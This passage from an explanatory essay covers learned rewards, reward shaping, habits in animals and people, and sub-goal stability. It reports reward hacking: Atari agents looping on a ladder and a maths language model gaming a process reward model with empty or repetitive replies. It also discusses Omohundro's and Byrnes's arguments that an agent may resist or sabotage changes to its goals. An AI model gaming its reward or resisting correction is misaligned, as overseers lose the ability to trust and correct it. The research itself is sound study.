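Suppose M is 20 and ε is 1/15. An agent that always moves spends an average of 15 steps in the common state, then one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 per cycle of 17 steps on average, or about 1.12 per step, and no policy does better. The worst policy goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, for an average of −1 per step.

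Suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives a reward of b at the instrumental goal. Staying there yields b per step, while the full cycle averages (20 + b)/17. Staying yields more if b is greater than 1.25. The proxy can therefore reward the terminal goal almost sixteen times as much as the instrumental one, and the agent will still stop at the instrumental goal and receive a true average of −1.

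The same happens if the error comes from mixing value into the reward. Relative to the common state, the instrumental goal has a value of about 16.8 and the terminal goal about 18.9. These are close because the instrumental goal is only one step from the large reward. A proxy that is 87% true reward and 13% value gives a reward of about 1.31 at the instrumental goal, which is enough to keep the agent there.

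Theorem 1 in the paper generalises this. However small the minimum degree of conflation, every policy that maximises the proxy has a true average of −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. For a mixture with at least 10% value, the proof shows that M above 900 and ε below 1/30 are sufficient. Potential-based shaping would avoid the problem because, without discounting, staying in a state would leave the potential unchanged and earn nothing extra.

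A similar mixture would fail in the key-and-door world. Suppose the reward for each step is nine-tenths of the original reward plus one-tenth of the value of the state the agent enters. An agent at D with the key gets 0.9 for leaving. If it goes back to S instead, it gets 0.09, and returning to D earns another 0.1. Repeating this forever is worth (0.09 + 0.9 × 0.1)/0.19, or about 0.947, which is more than the 0.9 for leaving, so the agent keeps walking between D and S and never opens the door.

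Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that make a world prone to this failure. Some states must have a high reward but be impossible to visit often, such as an exit that ends the episode. Others must have a high value and be easy to revisit, but have a true reward well below average.

They illustrate these conditions with an imaginary AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A therapist may ask a patient to resist washing their hands for one minute, then gradually increase the time. If the learned reward increases with each short success, and cured patients stop coming, the AI could get the most reward by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely.

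The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to be more general but leave a general theorem to future work. They also think their definition is probably too strict for real systems, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. The theorem shows that a small error can be disastrous, but not how often this happens.

### How value enters a learned reward

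Designers can put value into a reward by hand, but value can also enter when a program learns the reward from people. In a common method, which Paul Christiano and colleagues described in 2017, a person compares two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one. The program then looks for a reward function that tends to give the preferred clips higher total rewards.

People often choose something for what it leads to. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she eats them for her health, she would welcome a healthier ice cream, but an assistant that has recorded that she enjoys vegetables will just cook more of them.

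In their model of such choices, a person judges a clip by its rewards plus the value of the state in which it ends. The probability of choosing clip h over clip h′ is

σ([rewards in h + V(end of h)] − [rewards in h′ + V(end of h′)])

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The common method uses the same formula without the two V terms.

Theorem 2 describes what the common method then learns if each comparison shows two single steps from the same state. The reward in that state is the same for both and cancels, so the person's choice depends only on the values of the two states the steps lead to. The program has no term for value, so it fits the difference as reward. With unlimited data, and comparisons that link every state to every other, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. The proof doesn't require the person's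 estimates of value to be right, so the learned reward would also include any mistaken beliefs the person has about what works.

In the three-state world, a person would almost always prefer a step to the instrumental goal over staying in the common state, because the step has a true reward 1 lower but leads to a value 16.8 higher. The program would therefore assign the instrumental goal a reward 16.8 higher. Theorem 3 shows that an agent trained on this learned reward stays at the instrumental goal whenever M is above (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). With ε at 1/15, this threshold is only about 1.08, so the failure no longer depends on an unusually large final reward. When the clips are longer, they contain more of the true rewards, so the program learns some combination of reward and value.

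### The agent on the ladder

Marklund and colleagues take their observed case from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018). That study trained agents on nine video games without showing them the score. The agents learned from demonstrations and from a reward model, a neural network trained on comparisons between 25-step clips, each about 1.7 seconds long.

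In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder to get a key. The agent received the learned reward for reaching the top rung, and it stayed there indefinitely. This fits both conditions, since completing the level would have ended the rewards and the agent could return to the top rung any number of times.

The case is weaker evidence about why the reward model valued the ladder. In most of the experiments, a program made the comparisons using the game's true score, so expectations about the future could not have affected them. Ibarz and colleagues also ran experiments with human contractors, but told them to judge only what was visible in the clips. Another possible cause is that the reward model scored single frames but learned from whole clips, so it could have credited frames that usually came just before a reward.

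Persistent exploitation of this kind appeared only when the researchers froze the reward model. While the model kept receiving new comparisons, an agent that stopped on a ladder would produce clips of itself there, and low ratings for those clips could correct the reward. Freezing the model made the learned reward fixed, so new ratings could no longer correct it.

### Scoring decisions instead of states

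A closely related mistake turns out to be much less harmful. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, assume that people judge a clip by how far its decisions fall short of the best ones. The common method then learns the optimal advantage function,

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

where Q* is the best return available after taking action a in state s. The advantage is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one, like the totals in the earlier table of shaping rewards with Φ = V*. Going back from the door to S, for example, has an advantage of −0.19.

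Knox and colleagues prove that an agent can safely use the exact advantage as its reward. The agent can't gain reward by repeating a loop because no step has a positive reward.

The two results come from similar assumptions about people. If two steps start from the same state and their outcomes are certain, judging them by value or by advantage gives the same preference. The results differ because Marklund and colleagues consider a reward that depends only on the state, so the program has to credit the place the agent reaches. If the reward depends on the action, the program can credit the decision to go there. With that reward, an agent that stands still in a good place gains nothing, and loses something if moving on would have been better.

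That protection weakens if the program learns only an approximation. Suppose it estimates the advantage of stepping from S to D with the key as 0.25 instead of 0, but gets everything else right. The estimates for going from D to S and back then add up to −0.19 + 0.25 = 0.06, so an agent that trains on them never leaves this loop. If every loop has a negative total, the agent instead tries to end the episode, even in tasks where it should continue.

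Marklund and colleagues say the experiments with approximate advantages showed poor performance in a set of tasks with endings. Knox and colleagues reach a milder conclusion. In 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds, they compared an agent that used the estimates as rewards with one that chose the action with the highest estimate. Performance differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, the loop totals correctly predicted which agent would do better, and in the other two both agents performed close to the best possible level.

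Knox and colleagues also found a partial remedy. If the program adds the same constant to every step, comparisons between clips of equal length don't change, but long episodes can look better or worse than short ones. The researchers therefore included steps after the end of an episode, with a reward of 0, which moved the highest estimate in each state towards 0. In a separate test, agents learned faster from the estimated advantage than from the true reward. The researchers still advise against treating the estimates as rewards, because some bias towards or against ending the episode often remains.

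### When a different reward works better

Barto, who co-wrote the textbook's warning against rewarding the means, later worked on the case for it. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) separates the measure the designers care about, called fitness, from the reward the agent learns from. It defines the optimal reward as the one that leads a particular agent to the highest average fitness across a set of environments. Fitness is itself one of the candidate rewards, so the optimal reward can't do worse than fitness, and it may do much better for an agent with limited time or ability.

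In the first experiment, food is in one corner of a 6×6 grid and water in another. Eating adds 1 to the agent's fitness and drinking adds nothing, but the agent can't eat while thirsty. After a drink, it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The locations vary between environments, so the agent has to learn them during its lifetime of 75,000 steps.

Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions. The best one was as follows.

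| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Has just eaten | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry almost all the time, so its reward is usually −0.05 when it is thirsty and −0.01 when it is not. It therefore gets 0.04 more per step for not being thirsty, although water adds no fitness. Every reward function that beat the best purely food-based one also penalised thirst. The simplest kind of reward, which was positive for eating and 0 for everything else, did very poorly.

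As with the key bonus, the size of the reward mattered a great deal. Some reward functions kept agents free of thirst far more often than the best one did, but those agents didn't eat enough. Only values in a narrow range around 0.04 beat the food-based reward.

*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) reported a larger effect. The agent was a simulated bird in a grid with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one of them. When the bird ate the worm, another appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The designers wanted the bird to eat as many worms as possible. It could see a worm only when they were on the same square, and it couldn't remember which corridors it had already checked.

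The researchers gave the bird a second reward for taking actions it had not taken recently from its current square. They tried different weights for the two rewards and chose those that led the bird to eat the most. These were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for the second reward.

| Agent | Worms eaten per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Acts at random | 60 |
| Uses the designers' own reward | 0.09 |
| Uses the best combined reward | 745 |
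| Remembers where worms could be and plans accordingly | 1,153 |

With the designers' own reward, the bird did far worse than one that moved at random, probably because it kept going back to where it had found a worm, and the next worm is never in the same place. The additional reward led it to move round the corridors, which made up for its missing memory well enough that it ate about 65% as many worms as an agent with a memory.

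In another experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. The added reward helped at intermediate depths, but at eight steps or more the bird could always plan a route to the worm and the designers' reward was already optimal. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits never benefits from a different reward.

This suggests a way to reconcile the two sides. Sutton and Barto's advice is right for an agent that can work out the means for itself, but other agents may need a reward for the means. Someone then has to check the result against the real objective. Singh and Sorg's teams did this by simulating agents under many rewards and measuring how much they ate. The boat's reward included no such check, and a person comparing short clips doesn't provide one either.

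Sorg and colleagues chose a new reward for each planning depth, so they didn't test how a reward designed for a weak planner would affect a strong one. They did test whether a reward still worked in a different environment. One agent had to find food around a dark room where it couldn't tell two squares apart, and the best reward penalised it for entering places it predicted badly. The agent was then given the same reward in a world where a fan blew it off course. It ate 782 worms per 10,000 steps there, compared with 806 under the best reward for that world and 335 under the designers' own.

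### Drives that evolution built in

Singh and colleagues chose the word "fitness" because they see evolution as a designer with the same problem. An animal can't learn from its own reproductive success, which comes too late and too rarely, so evolution has supplied rewards for behavior that usually leads to it, such as eating and drinking.

Exploration and play may have a similar origin. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues review evidence that animals don't explore and play only because they have learned that doing so leads to food. Hungry rats sometimes explore unfamiliar places instead of eating, and monkeys press a bar to look out of a window. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring is useful.

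Animals lose interest in a signal they have learned to associate with food unless food continues to follow it often enough, but the opportunity to explore keeps its appeal without any such pairing. If evolution did make exploration rewarding in itself, the resulting drive lasts longer than an interest based on learned value, but it also persists when exploring isn't currently useful. Taste has the same drawback, since animals eagerly eat food that does nothing for their bodily needs.

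A second experiment from 2009, which the later paper describes in more detail, shows why a built-in reward could still be worthwhile. Two boxes stood in corners of a grid. A closed box normally contained food, but the agent had to eat as soon as it opened the box or the food escaped. In one version, there was no food for the first half of the agent's 20,000-step life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.01 when one box was half-open and −0.05 otherwise, so opening a box reduced the penalty even when the box was empty.

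Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening boxes and began eating at a nearly constant rate as soon as food appeared. Agents with the best food-based reward still had to learn that boxes led to food. The built-in reward reflected the fact that food came from boxes in every environment, but each agent had to learn where its own boxes were. Under some other rewards, agents opened boxes even more often but didn't take the time to eat.

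In these experiments the researchers searched directly for the best reward. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action (2024)* describes a model closer to natural selection, in which agents inherit reward functions from their parents and their survival depends on their age and energy. Rewards that help a population grow should spread without anyone ranking the agents.

### Rewards for each step of reasoning

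Designers of language models that solve maths problems face the same choice. An automatic check of the final answer gives a reward that is hard to dispute, but it comes only once, at the end of a response that may be very long. A process reward model also scores each step of the reasoning. Researchers had used such models successfully to pick the best of several finished answers, but the DeepSeek-R1 paper lists training with them among its unsuccessful attempts.

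Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Stop Summation*. They trained a process reward model on PRM800K, a dataset of human judgments about whether individual steps are correct. They then used its scores to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model for mathematics, on about 8,000 problems. As is usual in reinforcement learning, the return from each step was the sum of the scores from that step onwards.

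Training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model's average score on five maths benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30. It had learned to write opening remarks that the process reward model scored highly, without solving the problem.

A nine-step response illustrates the cause. Its first three steps set out the approach, and the other six attempted a solution that went wrong at the fifth step and led to a wrong answer. The summed scores were 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82 for the three opening steps and negative for all six solution steps. Training therefore made the opening more likely and the solution steps less likely, including the fourth, which was correct. The model could improve its total by keeping the opening and dropping the rest.

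Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum, so that a response's score is the score of its worst step. Adding another high-scoring remark can't raise the minimum, which removes the incentive to add them. In the same example, all nine steps now had negative returns, and the largest penalty fell on the fifth step, where the first error occurred.

The change helped considerably. With the minimum and no answer-checking, the model's best saved version reached a reported average of 49.3, although its five listed scores average 48.3. Training only on checked answers also gave 48.3. The main benefit of the process rewards was speed, since they reached a similar accuracy on one benchmark in about 30% of the training steps.

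But at training step 270 the model began exploiting the scores by giving replies such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. The process reward model scored each step of a response without information about whether anything would follow, so it gave these harmless openings high scores. Every run that relied only on process rewards eventually failed in this way. With a different method of comparing responses, which penalised those with more steps, the model put its entire answer into one very long step.

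The most effective remedy was to check the final answers to a tenth of the problems. The average score rose to 53.3, and training remained stable. Most of that gain came from one benchmark, AMC23, where the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5, but two other base models also improved by two to three points on average.

Checking answers did not keep training stable when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process rewards in a run with the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B. At step 361, the model began producing long, repetitive responses that the answer-checker accepted as correct, and by step 365 its accuracy had collapsed. Giving such responses no reward didn't help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways that the researchers' test for repetition missed.

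## What makes a sub-goal stable

The late collapse in Cheng and colleagues' training run showed that a fixed reward doesn't guarantee fixed behaviour, and it doesn't guarantee lasting sub-goals either. How long a sub-goal lasts depends on the situation, and a sub-goal that is secure in one situation can be fragile in another. The agent may go on training on the same reward in the same world, the world may change, or the source of the reward may disappear. An agent that can reason about its own goals may also act to keep or revise them.

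### More training in the same world

In the key-and-door world, the value of K reached 0.81 in the third episode and then stopped changing. Something similar holds in every finite world with fixed rules, a fixed reward function and a discount factor below 1, because only one set of optimal values is possible there. The best Q-value for taking action a in state s has to satisfy

Q(s, a) = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

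where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. If chance affects what happens next, the right-hand side is an average over the possible next states.

Suppose two sets of Q-values both satisfied this equation, and let g be the largest gap between them. The reward r is the same for both, so they can differ only because of the values of the next states. Those values differ by at most g, and the equation multiplies that difference by γ. If γ is 0.9, g can't be larger than 0.9g, so g must be 0 and the two sets are identical.

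*An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (Regehr and Ayoub, 2021) also shows that Q-learning finds these values with probability 1 under certain conditions. The agent must store a separate value for each action in each state and never stop trying all of them. For each action in each state, the step sizes (the learning rate α at each update) must add up to infinity, so that the agent can correct an error of any size, but their squares must have a finite sum, so that the effect of random outcomes dies away. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meets both requirements.

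The proof uses an imaginary world built from the agent's records. When the agent takes an action in a state of this world, it replays a past occasion when it took the same action in the same state. It considers the latest occasion first and may skip to earlier ones, with probabilities that depend on the step sizes. The optimal values in this world are exactly the agent's current Q-values. As the records accumulate, the replayed rewards and moves come to match those of the real world, so the Q-values approach the correct ones.

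Holding the key at S is therefore worth an extra 0.171 as long as the building, the reward and the discount factor stay the same. An agent that meets the conditions can't lose this value by training longer.

The theorem determines the values but not always the policy. If the designers place a second key one step from S in another direction, fetching either key is worth 0.729. The agent might switch between them whenever a tiny error makes one seem more valuable. It would then have a stable sub-goal of having a key, but not of going to K.

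### Networks and near-ties

Most modern agents use neural networks instead of storing a separate value for each action, so the convergence proof doesn't cover them. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) measured how often an update changes the greedy action, the one with the highest estimated value. In a typical run of DQN, an agent that learns to play Atari games, a single update changed the greedy action in about 10% of all states. This was orders of magnitude more than the researchers expected, and much of the change may not have been needed to improve the policy.

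*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how such changes can build on one another. Each update on a small batch of experience also alters the network's outputs for states outside the batch. Unintended changes in the values then affect the policy, and the changed policy affects the next round of value estimates.

Small errors in estimated values can matter because the best action is often only slightly better than the next one. At the start of the key-and-door world, fetching the key has a value of 0.729, and pushing at the shut door once before fetching the key has a value of 0.656. With a discount factor of 0.99, the values would be about 0.970 and 0.961. An error of 0.01 in either estimate could then send the agent to the door, even though the network still gave a high value to having the key.

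This makes the agent's behaviour less steady, but if 10% of its preferred actions change, 10% of its sub-goals need not change too. Later updates may reverse many of the changes. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* found that the changes were a significant source of exploration, so they may help an agent discover better routes.

The agent's experience changes too, because its policy determines what it sees. Once the agent walks straight to the key in every episode, it learns little about the rest of the building, and the network's estimates for those places can drift. In two-level agents, the results of the manager's sub-goals also change as the worker learns.

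### When the exit stops paying

The devaluation test can show how a sub-goal responds to a change in the source of reward. Suppose entering the exit, E, now gives a reward of 0. A planner whose model includes this change immediately stops fetching the key, because the key was useful only for reaching the reward at the end of the route.

A model-free learner has to learn from experience that the exit is no longer rewarded. With a step size of 0.1, each unrewarded exit removes a tenth of the door's remaining value, so after ten visits the value is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The values of earlier states take longer to fall. If the agent keeps to its usual route, its estimates change as follows.

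| Unpaid episodes | S, without the key | K, with the key | S, with the key | D, with the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| 30 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

The loss of value spreads back from the exit, just as the original value did. Each state's value is updated from the value of the next state, which is still falling. The key's value takes about 29 episodes to fall to the level that the door's value reached in ten.

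An agent that stores a value for each action would abandon the route sooner. After three unrewarded exits, its stored values would be 0.73 for leaving and 0.81 for stepping back to S. It would then wander between the door and the key until those estimates had also fallen.

The shrinking step sizes in the convergence theorem make the delay much longer. With steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the estimated value of leaving is the average of all the rewards the agent has received for it. After 1,000 rewarded exits and ten unrewarded ones, that average is still 0.99. The conditions that guarantee convergence in an unchanging world therefore make the agent slow to respond to a change in rewards.

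### A useless step that causes no error

When the exit stops giving a reward, every visit to it produces a temporal-difference error. Suppose instead that the exit still gives a reward but the door is propped open, so the agent no longer needs the key. If it fetches the key anyway, it leaves after four moves and receives exactly the return it expected. Its estimates along that route are correct, so the error is 0 at every step and nothing discourages the detour.

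The agent can discover the shorter route only by exploring, which may take a long time. When it first steps through the open door without the key, it enters a state it has never visited, with a stored value of 0, so the update lowers the estimated value of moving right from the start. With a step size of 0.1, the agent needs 28 of these trips before it prefers the direct route, even if it continues to the exit every time. If it makes one such trip every 20 episodes on average, it needs about 560 episodes.

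### Rats that stop working for sugar

*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) summarises the original devaluation experiment, which Adams and Dickinson carried out in 1981. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters then gave some rats the pellets with injections of lithium chloride, which made them ill. Other rats had the pellets and the illness at separate times. When the lever returned, the rats that associated the pellets with illness pressed it less than the others. Pressing produced no pellets during this test, so the rats couldn't have learned the pellets' new value from the results of their presses.

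In later experiments, this depended on the amount of training. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports that rats with moderate training work less for a food they no longer want, but after extensive training they keep pressing for it, which researchers take as a sign of habit.

Balleine and colleagues studied a two-step task, which is closer to the key and the door. Sixteen thirsty rats learned to perform two actions in sequence for a drink. Half pulled a chain and then pressed a lever, and the others did the reverse. After one session in which the drink was a sugar solution, half the rats immediately received lithium chloride, which made them ill. The others received it six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sugar. In a test the next day, the rats that fell ill right after the session performed the second action less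 often than the others, but they performed the first just as often.

In a follow-up experiment, every rat received the injection immediately, and half of them then tasted the sugar solution again before the test. The rats that tasted the sugar again performed the first action less often than rats that had tasted water. In the earlier experiment, the first action, which corresponds to fetching the key, had persisted because the rats had not yet experienced the sugar as unpleasant.

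The order of these effects resembles the table of falling values, but the mechanism must be different. A model-free learner would have to repeat the route before the loss of value could reach the first step. Dayan's *Motivated Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar experiment in which rats that had eaten their fill tasted the food pellets again with no lever or chain available. This made them less willing to perform the first action later, so their choice must have depended on some representation of the food at the end of the sequence.

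An animal may therefore persist because it has an outdated idea of what its goal is worth, rather than out of habit. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* (Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues) likewise found that making rats less hungry didn't measurably reduce their pressing unless they had already eaten the pellets when they weren't hungry.

The effect of extra training also varies between animal studies. In *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity*, only mice with brief training pressed less for a devalued reward. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, access to alcohol before the test reduced pressing for alcohol even after at least 100 training sessions. Some of those rats became less sensitive to devaluation over time, while others became more sensitive or hardly changed.

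### The search for habits in people

In a study of 31 people, Tricomi and colleagues found that three days of training made participants less sensitive to devaluation than one day did. De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce such an effect and failed each time.

In one experiment, 74 students learned to press foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. One group had six training trials and the other had 99. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the participants that it was safe. If practice had created a habit, the group with 99 trials should have pressed the pedal for the safe wrist more often than the other group, but the researchers found no evidence that it did.

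The last experiment was closer to the original study. Fifty-one people pressed keys for M&Ms and popcorn, then ate as much as they wanted of one of the two. One group had trained for one day and averaged about 2,100 presses, while the other had trained for three days and averaged about 11,400. In the test, both groups reduced their pressing for the snack they had just eaten by about 1.4 presses per second more than their pressing for the other snack. A statistical comparison gave moderate evidence against any effect of training time.

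De Wit and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from these failures. In all five experiments, people still made some responses for outcomes they no longer wanted, and these could have been habits. Longer training might have had an effect. In the two snack experiments, participants also heard each day that they didn't have to continue pressing, which may have kept the purpose of the task in their minds.

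Newer methods have had more success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* used a mobile game and found that habits became more common with longer training. But the most engaged participants, who had more practice and more rewards, were more likely to remain goal-directed. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* produced inflexible responses within about an hour. However, the researchers had to exclude about half the participants in one version of the task and 30% in another, and they have not yet compared the results with everyday habits.

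So repetition alone doesn't determine whether a step will persist after it stops serving its purpose. It is also unclear whether habits in people work like the stored values of a model-free agent. De Wit and colleagues cite two studies in which people's model-based learning, but not their model-free learning, predicted how well they adjusted to devaluation. In the app study, model-free learning was even associated with goal-directed behaviour.

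### A lever that became attractive overnight

A sub-goal can also gain value when the source of reward changes. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) repeatedly showed rats a metal lever just before squirting water about three times as salty as the sea into their mouths. The rats disliked the water, and after at least 50 pairings they turned away from the lever whenever it appeared, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall. They approached and nibbled a second lever that came before sugar water.

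The researchers then gave the rats two drugs that imitate the body's signals of salt deficiency, a condition the rats had never experienced. The next day, the rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, and sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day, although they hadn't tasted the salt since the injections. Their response to the sugar lever didn't change, and they still ignored a third lever that had never predicted anything. When their salt levels returned to normal, the attraction faded and some of the aversion came back.

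*Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) argues that stored values can't explain this. Everything the rats had experienced with the lever was unpleasant, so a model-free value would have remained negative until they tasted the salt again. The rats must have remembered that the lever meant salt and combined that memory with their current need for salt. The lever's value changed within a day even though the link between the lever and salt was stable.

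A sub-goal can come and go even when the rule for reward stays fixed. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, discuss a theory in which animals have desired internal states, called set-points, and the reward for an action is how much closer it brings them to those states. Under this rule, water is worth a lot to a thirsty animal and nothing to one that has drunk enough, so the sub-goal of finding water can appear and disappear indefinitely.

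The rats' attraction was not a sensible plan, however, because the lever wasn't salty and pressing it had never produced salt. In 1961 Keller and Marian Breland, psychologists who trained animals commercially, described a more harmful attachment to a signal for food. They taught a raccoon to pick up a coin and drop it into a metal box for food. The raccoon was slow to let go of the coin, and when the task required two coins, it rubbed them together for long periods and dipped them into the box without releasing them. This got worse over time, even though the raccoon got no food until it gave up the coins.

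The Brelands concluded that learned behaviour tends to drift towards an animal's instincts, and raccoons naturally rub and wash their food. The coins had been only a means of getting food, but the raccoon began to treat them like food. This shows that an animal can start treating a means as if it were the reward, even when this reduces the reward it gets. But the raccoon's behaviour depended on an inborn routine, so it is weak evidence that a computer program without such routines would do the same.

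### A planner with edited desires

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes describes how desires might persist in an agent that can plan. He divides the agent into two parts. One part makes plans to satisfy its desires but starts with none. The other part, which he calls a little demon, can edit those desires. The demon represents the learning algorithm that uses rewards to correct the value function.

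The demon compares the planner's rating of a situation with the reward that arrives. If the planner rates the situation at 10 points and the reward is −5, the demon lowers the desirability of whatever the planner was thinking about at the time. The demon doesn't understand the world or know what the desires mean, so it relies on simple rules and may change the wrong desire. The combined system tends towards higher reward, but the planner pursues what it has come to desire, which may not include reward itself.

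The demon acts only when there is an error. Byrnes calls the result "finders keepers", because the first desire that accurately predicts a reward stays. A child learns that eating sweets predicts a certain reward. Years later, they learn that certain brain signals predict it equally well. The idea of eating sweets already fully predicts the reward, so there is no error to make the brain signals desirable.

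Suppose a trained agent in the key-and-door world estimates value by adding up weights for the features it notices, and "holding the key" at S has a weight of 0.9. The designers then install a green lamp at S that lights up whenever the agent has the key. The lamp's weight starts at 0, so the total estimate is still 0.9. That estimate is correct, so the error is 0 and the lamp's weight never rises. Psychologists have found the same effect in animals and call it blocking. If the lamp had been there from the beginning, and the agent had adjusted both weights equally, each would have reached 0.45.

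The order in which an agent learns things can have a lasting effect on what it wants. For example, an agent may learn in a building where it can get through the door exactly when it has a key. If it first learns to value having a key, it may never learn to value being able to get through the door, which is the more useful sub-goal. The difference will appear only when someone props the door open and the agent can get through without a key.

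This protection ends when the prediction fails. If the door's value fell to 0.9, the error at S would be 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09. With a step size of 0.1, both weights would fall by 0.009, so the lamp's weight would drop even though the reward had never raised it. According to Byrnes, other factors also affect which idea gains value, including how closely it precedes the reward and whether the learning system favours simple sensory signals.

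### Would an agent protect its own sub-goals?

Omohundro argued in 2008 that a rational agent will usually try to keep its goals. It judges a possible change to them by the goals it has now, and a future version with different goals would probably do less to achieve the current ones. His example was an agent that loves books. If someone altered it to enjoy burning books, it would later destroy the ones it now wants to preserve, so it has a reason to prevent the alteration.

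This argument applies only to an agent that represents its own goals and knows that something could change them. It doesn't apply to a table of values, which has no way to prevent updates. Southan and colleagues dispute the argument even for agents that meet these conditions.

Byrnes accepts that goal stability is useful for most purposes, so he expects that a planner that learns about the demon will, by default, try to sabotage it. But he doesn't think people defend every desire equally. He wouldn't mind losing his preference for chocolate ice cream over strawberry, but he would care very much if he gradually stopped loving his children. An agent might also come to approve of the demon's edits, which is part of what researchers call corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction.

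Omohundro's argument applies much less strongly to sub-goals than to final goals. Suppose an agent wants only to leave a building and plans to fetch the key, then learns that the door is open. Fetching the key would now only delay it, so wanting to leave gives it a reason to abandon that sub-goal. It would have no reason to object if someone removed the sub-goal, because that would help it leave.

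The situation is different if the agent has come to value keys for themselves, as happened with taking out the phone in Byrnes's example. The agent would then judge a future without key-collecting by its present desire for keys, so it would have the same reason to resist as the book lover. The argument would apply fully to key-collecting, even if keys no longer helped the agent leave.

Juechems and Summerfield suggest that this might happen in people when they acquire new set-points for things like financial stability or professional status. Money is useful mainly for what it can buy, but a set-point for money could persist after a person no longer needed to buy anything with it. A set-point could also limit the pursuit, because reaching the desired amount would remove the drive for more, so an agent with a set-point of one key would not collect a hundred.

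### Lasting and useful

A sub-goal that tracks the reward lasts only while it is useful. One that resists correction can last much longer, but it may no longer serve the reward. For an agent with a hard-coded reward, the first kind looks clearly better, because the agent stops seeking the key when the key stops helping.

That judgement assumes that the reward still reflects what the designers want. Suppose the exit stops giving a reward because its sensor has failed. The designers still want the robot to leave, but a robot whose sub-goals track the reward will eventually stop fetching the key. A robot that values leaving for its own sake would keep doing what they want. But if the designers had stopped the reward because the area outside had become dangerous, that robot's persistence would be harmful. The robot receives the same signal in both cases, a reward of 0 where it expected 1.

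The salt-deprived rats suggest that an agent could keep some parts of a sub-goal stable while others change. They kept what they had learned about the lever but quickly changed how attractive they found it. Byrnes proposes a similar arrangement for artificial agents. Learned "assessment functions" would predict specific consequences of a plan, such as how likely it is to lead to eating salt, and a simpler function would set how much each consequence currently matters. A robot built this way could remember that keys open doors and how to fetch one, even after its designers changed how much leaving mattered.

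Byrnes compares this to a car's steering wheel, which has to turn the wheels at once. The agent's designers would still have to set the importance of each consequence correctly, and an agent that understood the arrangement might try to stop them from changing it. Byrnes says he has no detailed plan for which assessments to use or how to train them.

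## What the trained agent ends up pursuing

Designers have to know what an agent pursues before they can adjust how much something matters to it. After training on a fixed reward, the agent might pursue the goal the designers intended, a sub-goal or other correlate of the reward, or the reward itself. In the key-and-door world, an agent that wants to leave, an agent that wants keys, and an agent that wants reward all take the same route and earn the same return, so no amount of training there would distinguish between them.

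A new building could. Suppose the corridor now extends further to the left, with a key on each of three squares but still only one door:

K₃ – K₂ – K₁ – S – D – E

One key is enough to open the door. An agent that pursues the exit takes the key at K₁ and leaves in four moves, for a return of 0.729. If it pursues keys instead, it continues to K₃ before turning back and takes eight moves, which lowers the return to 0.9⁷, or about 0.478.

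An agent that pursues reward would also take one key and leave. To distinguish it from an agent whose goal is to leave, the experimenter has to make a second change, such as installing a panel at S that sends a reward of 1 and ends the episode while the agent is still inside.

| What the agent pursues | Training building | Three keys, one door | Three keys, one door and the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
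| Leaving | fetches the key and leaves | takes the nearest key and leaves | takes the nearest key and leaves |
| Keys | fetches the key and leaves | takes all three keys, then leaves | takes all three keys, then leaves |
| Reward | fetches the key and leaves | takes the nearest key and leaves | presses the panel |

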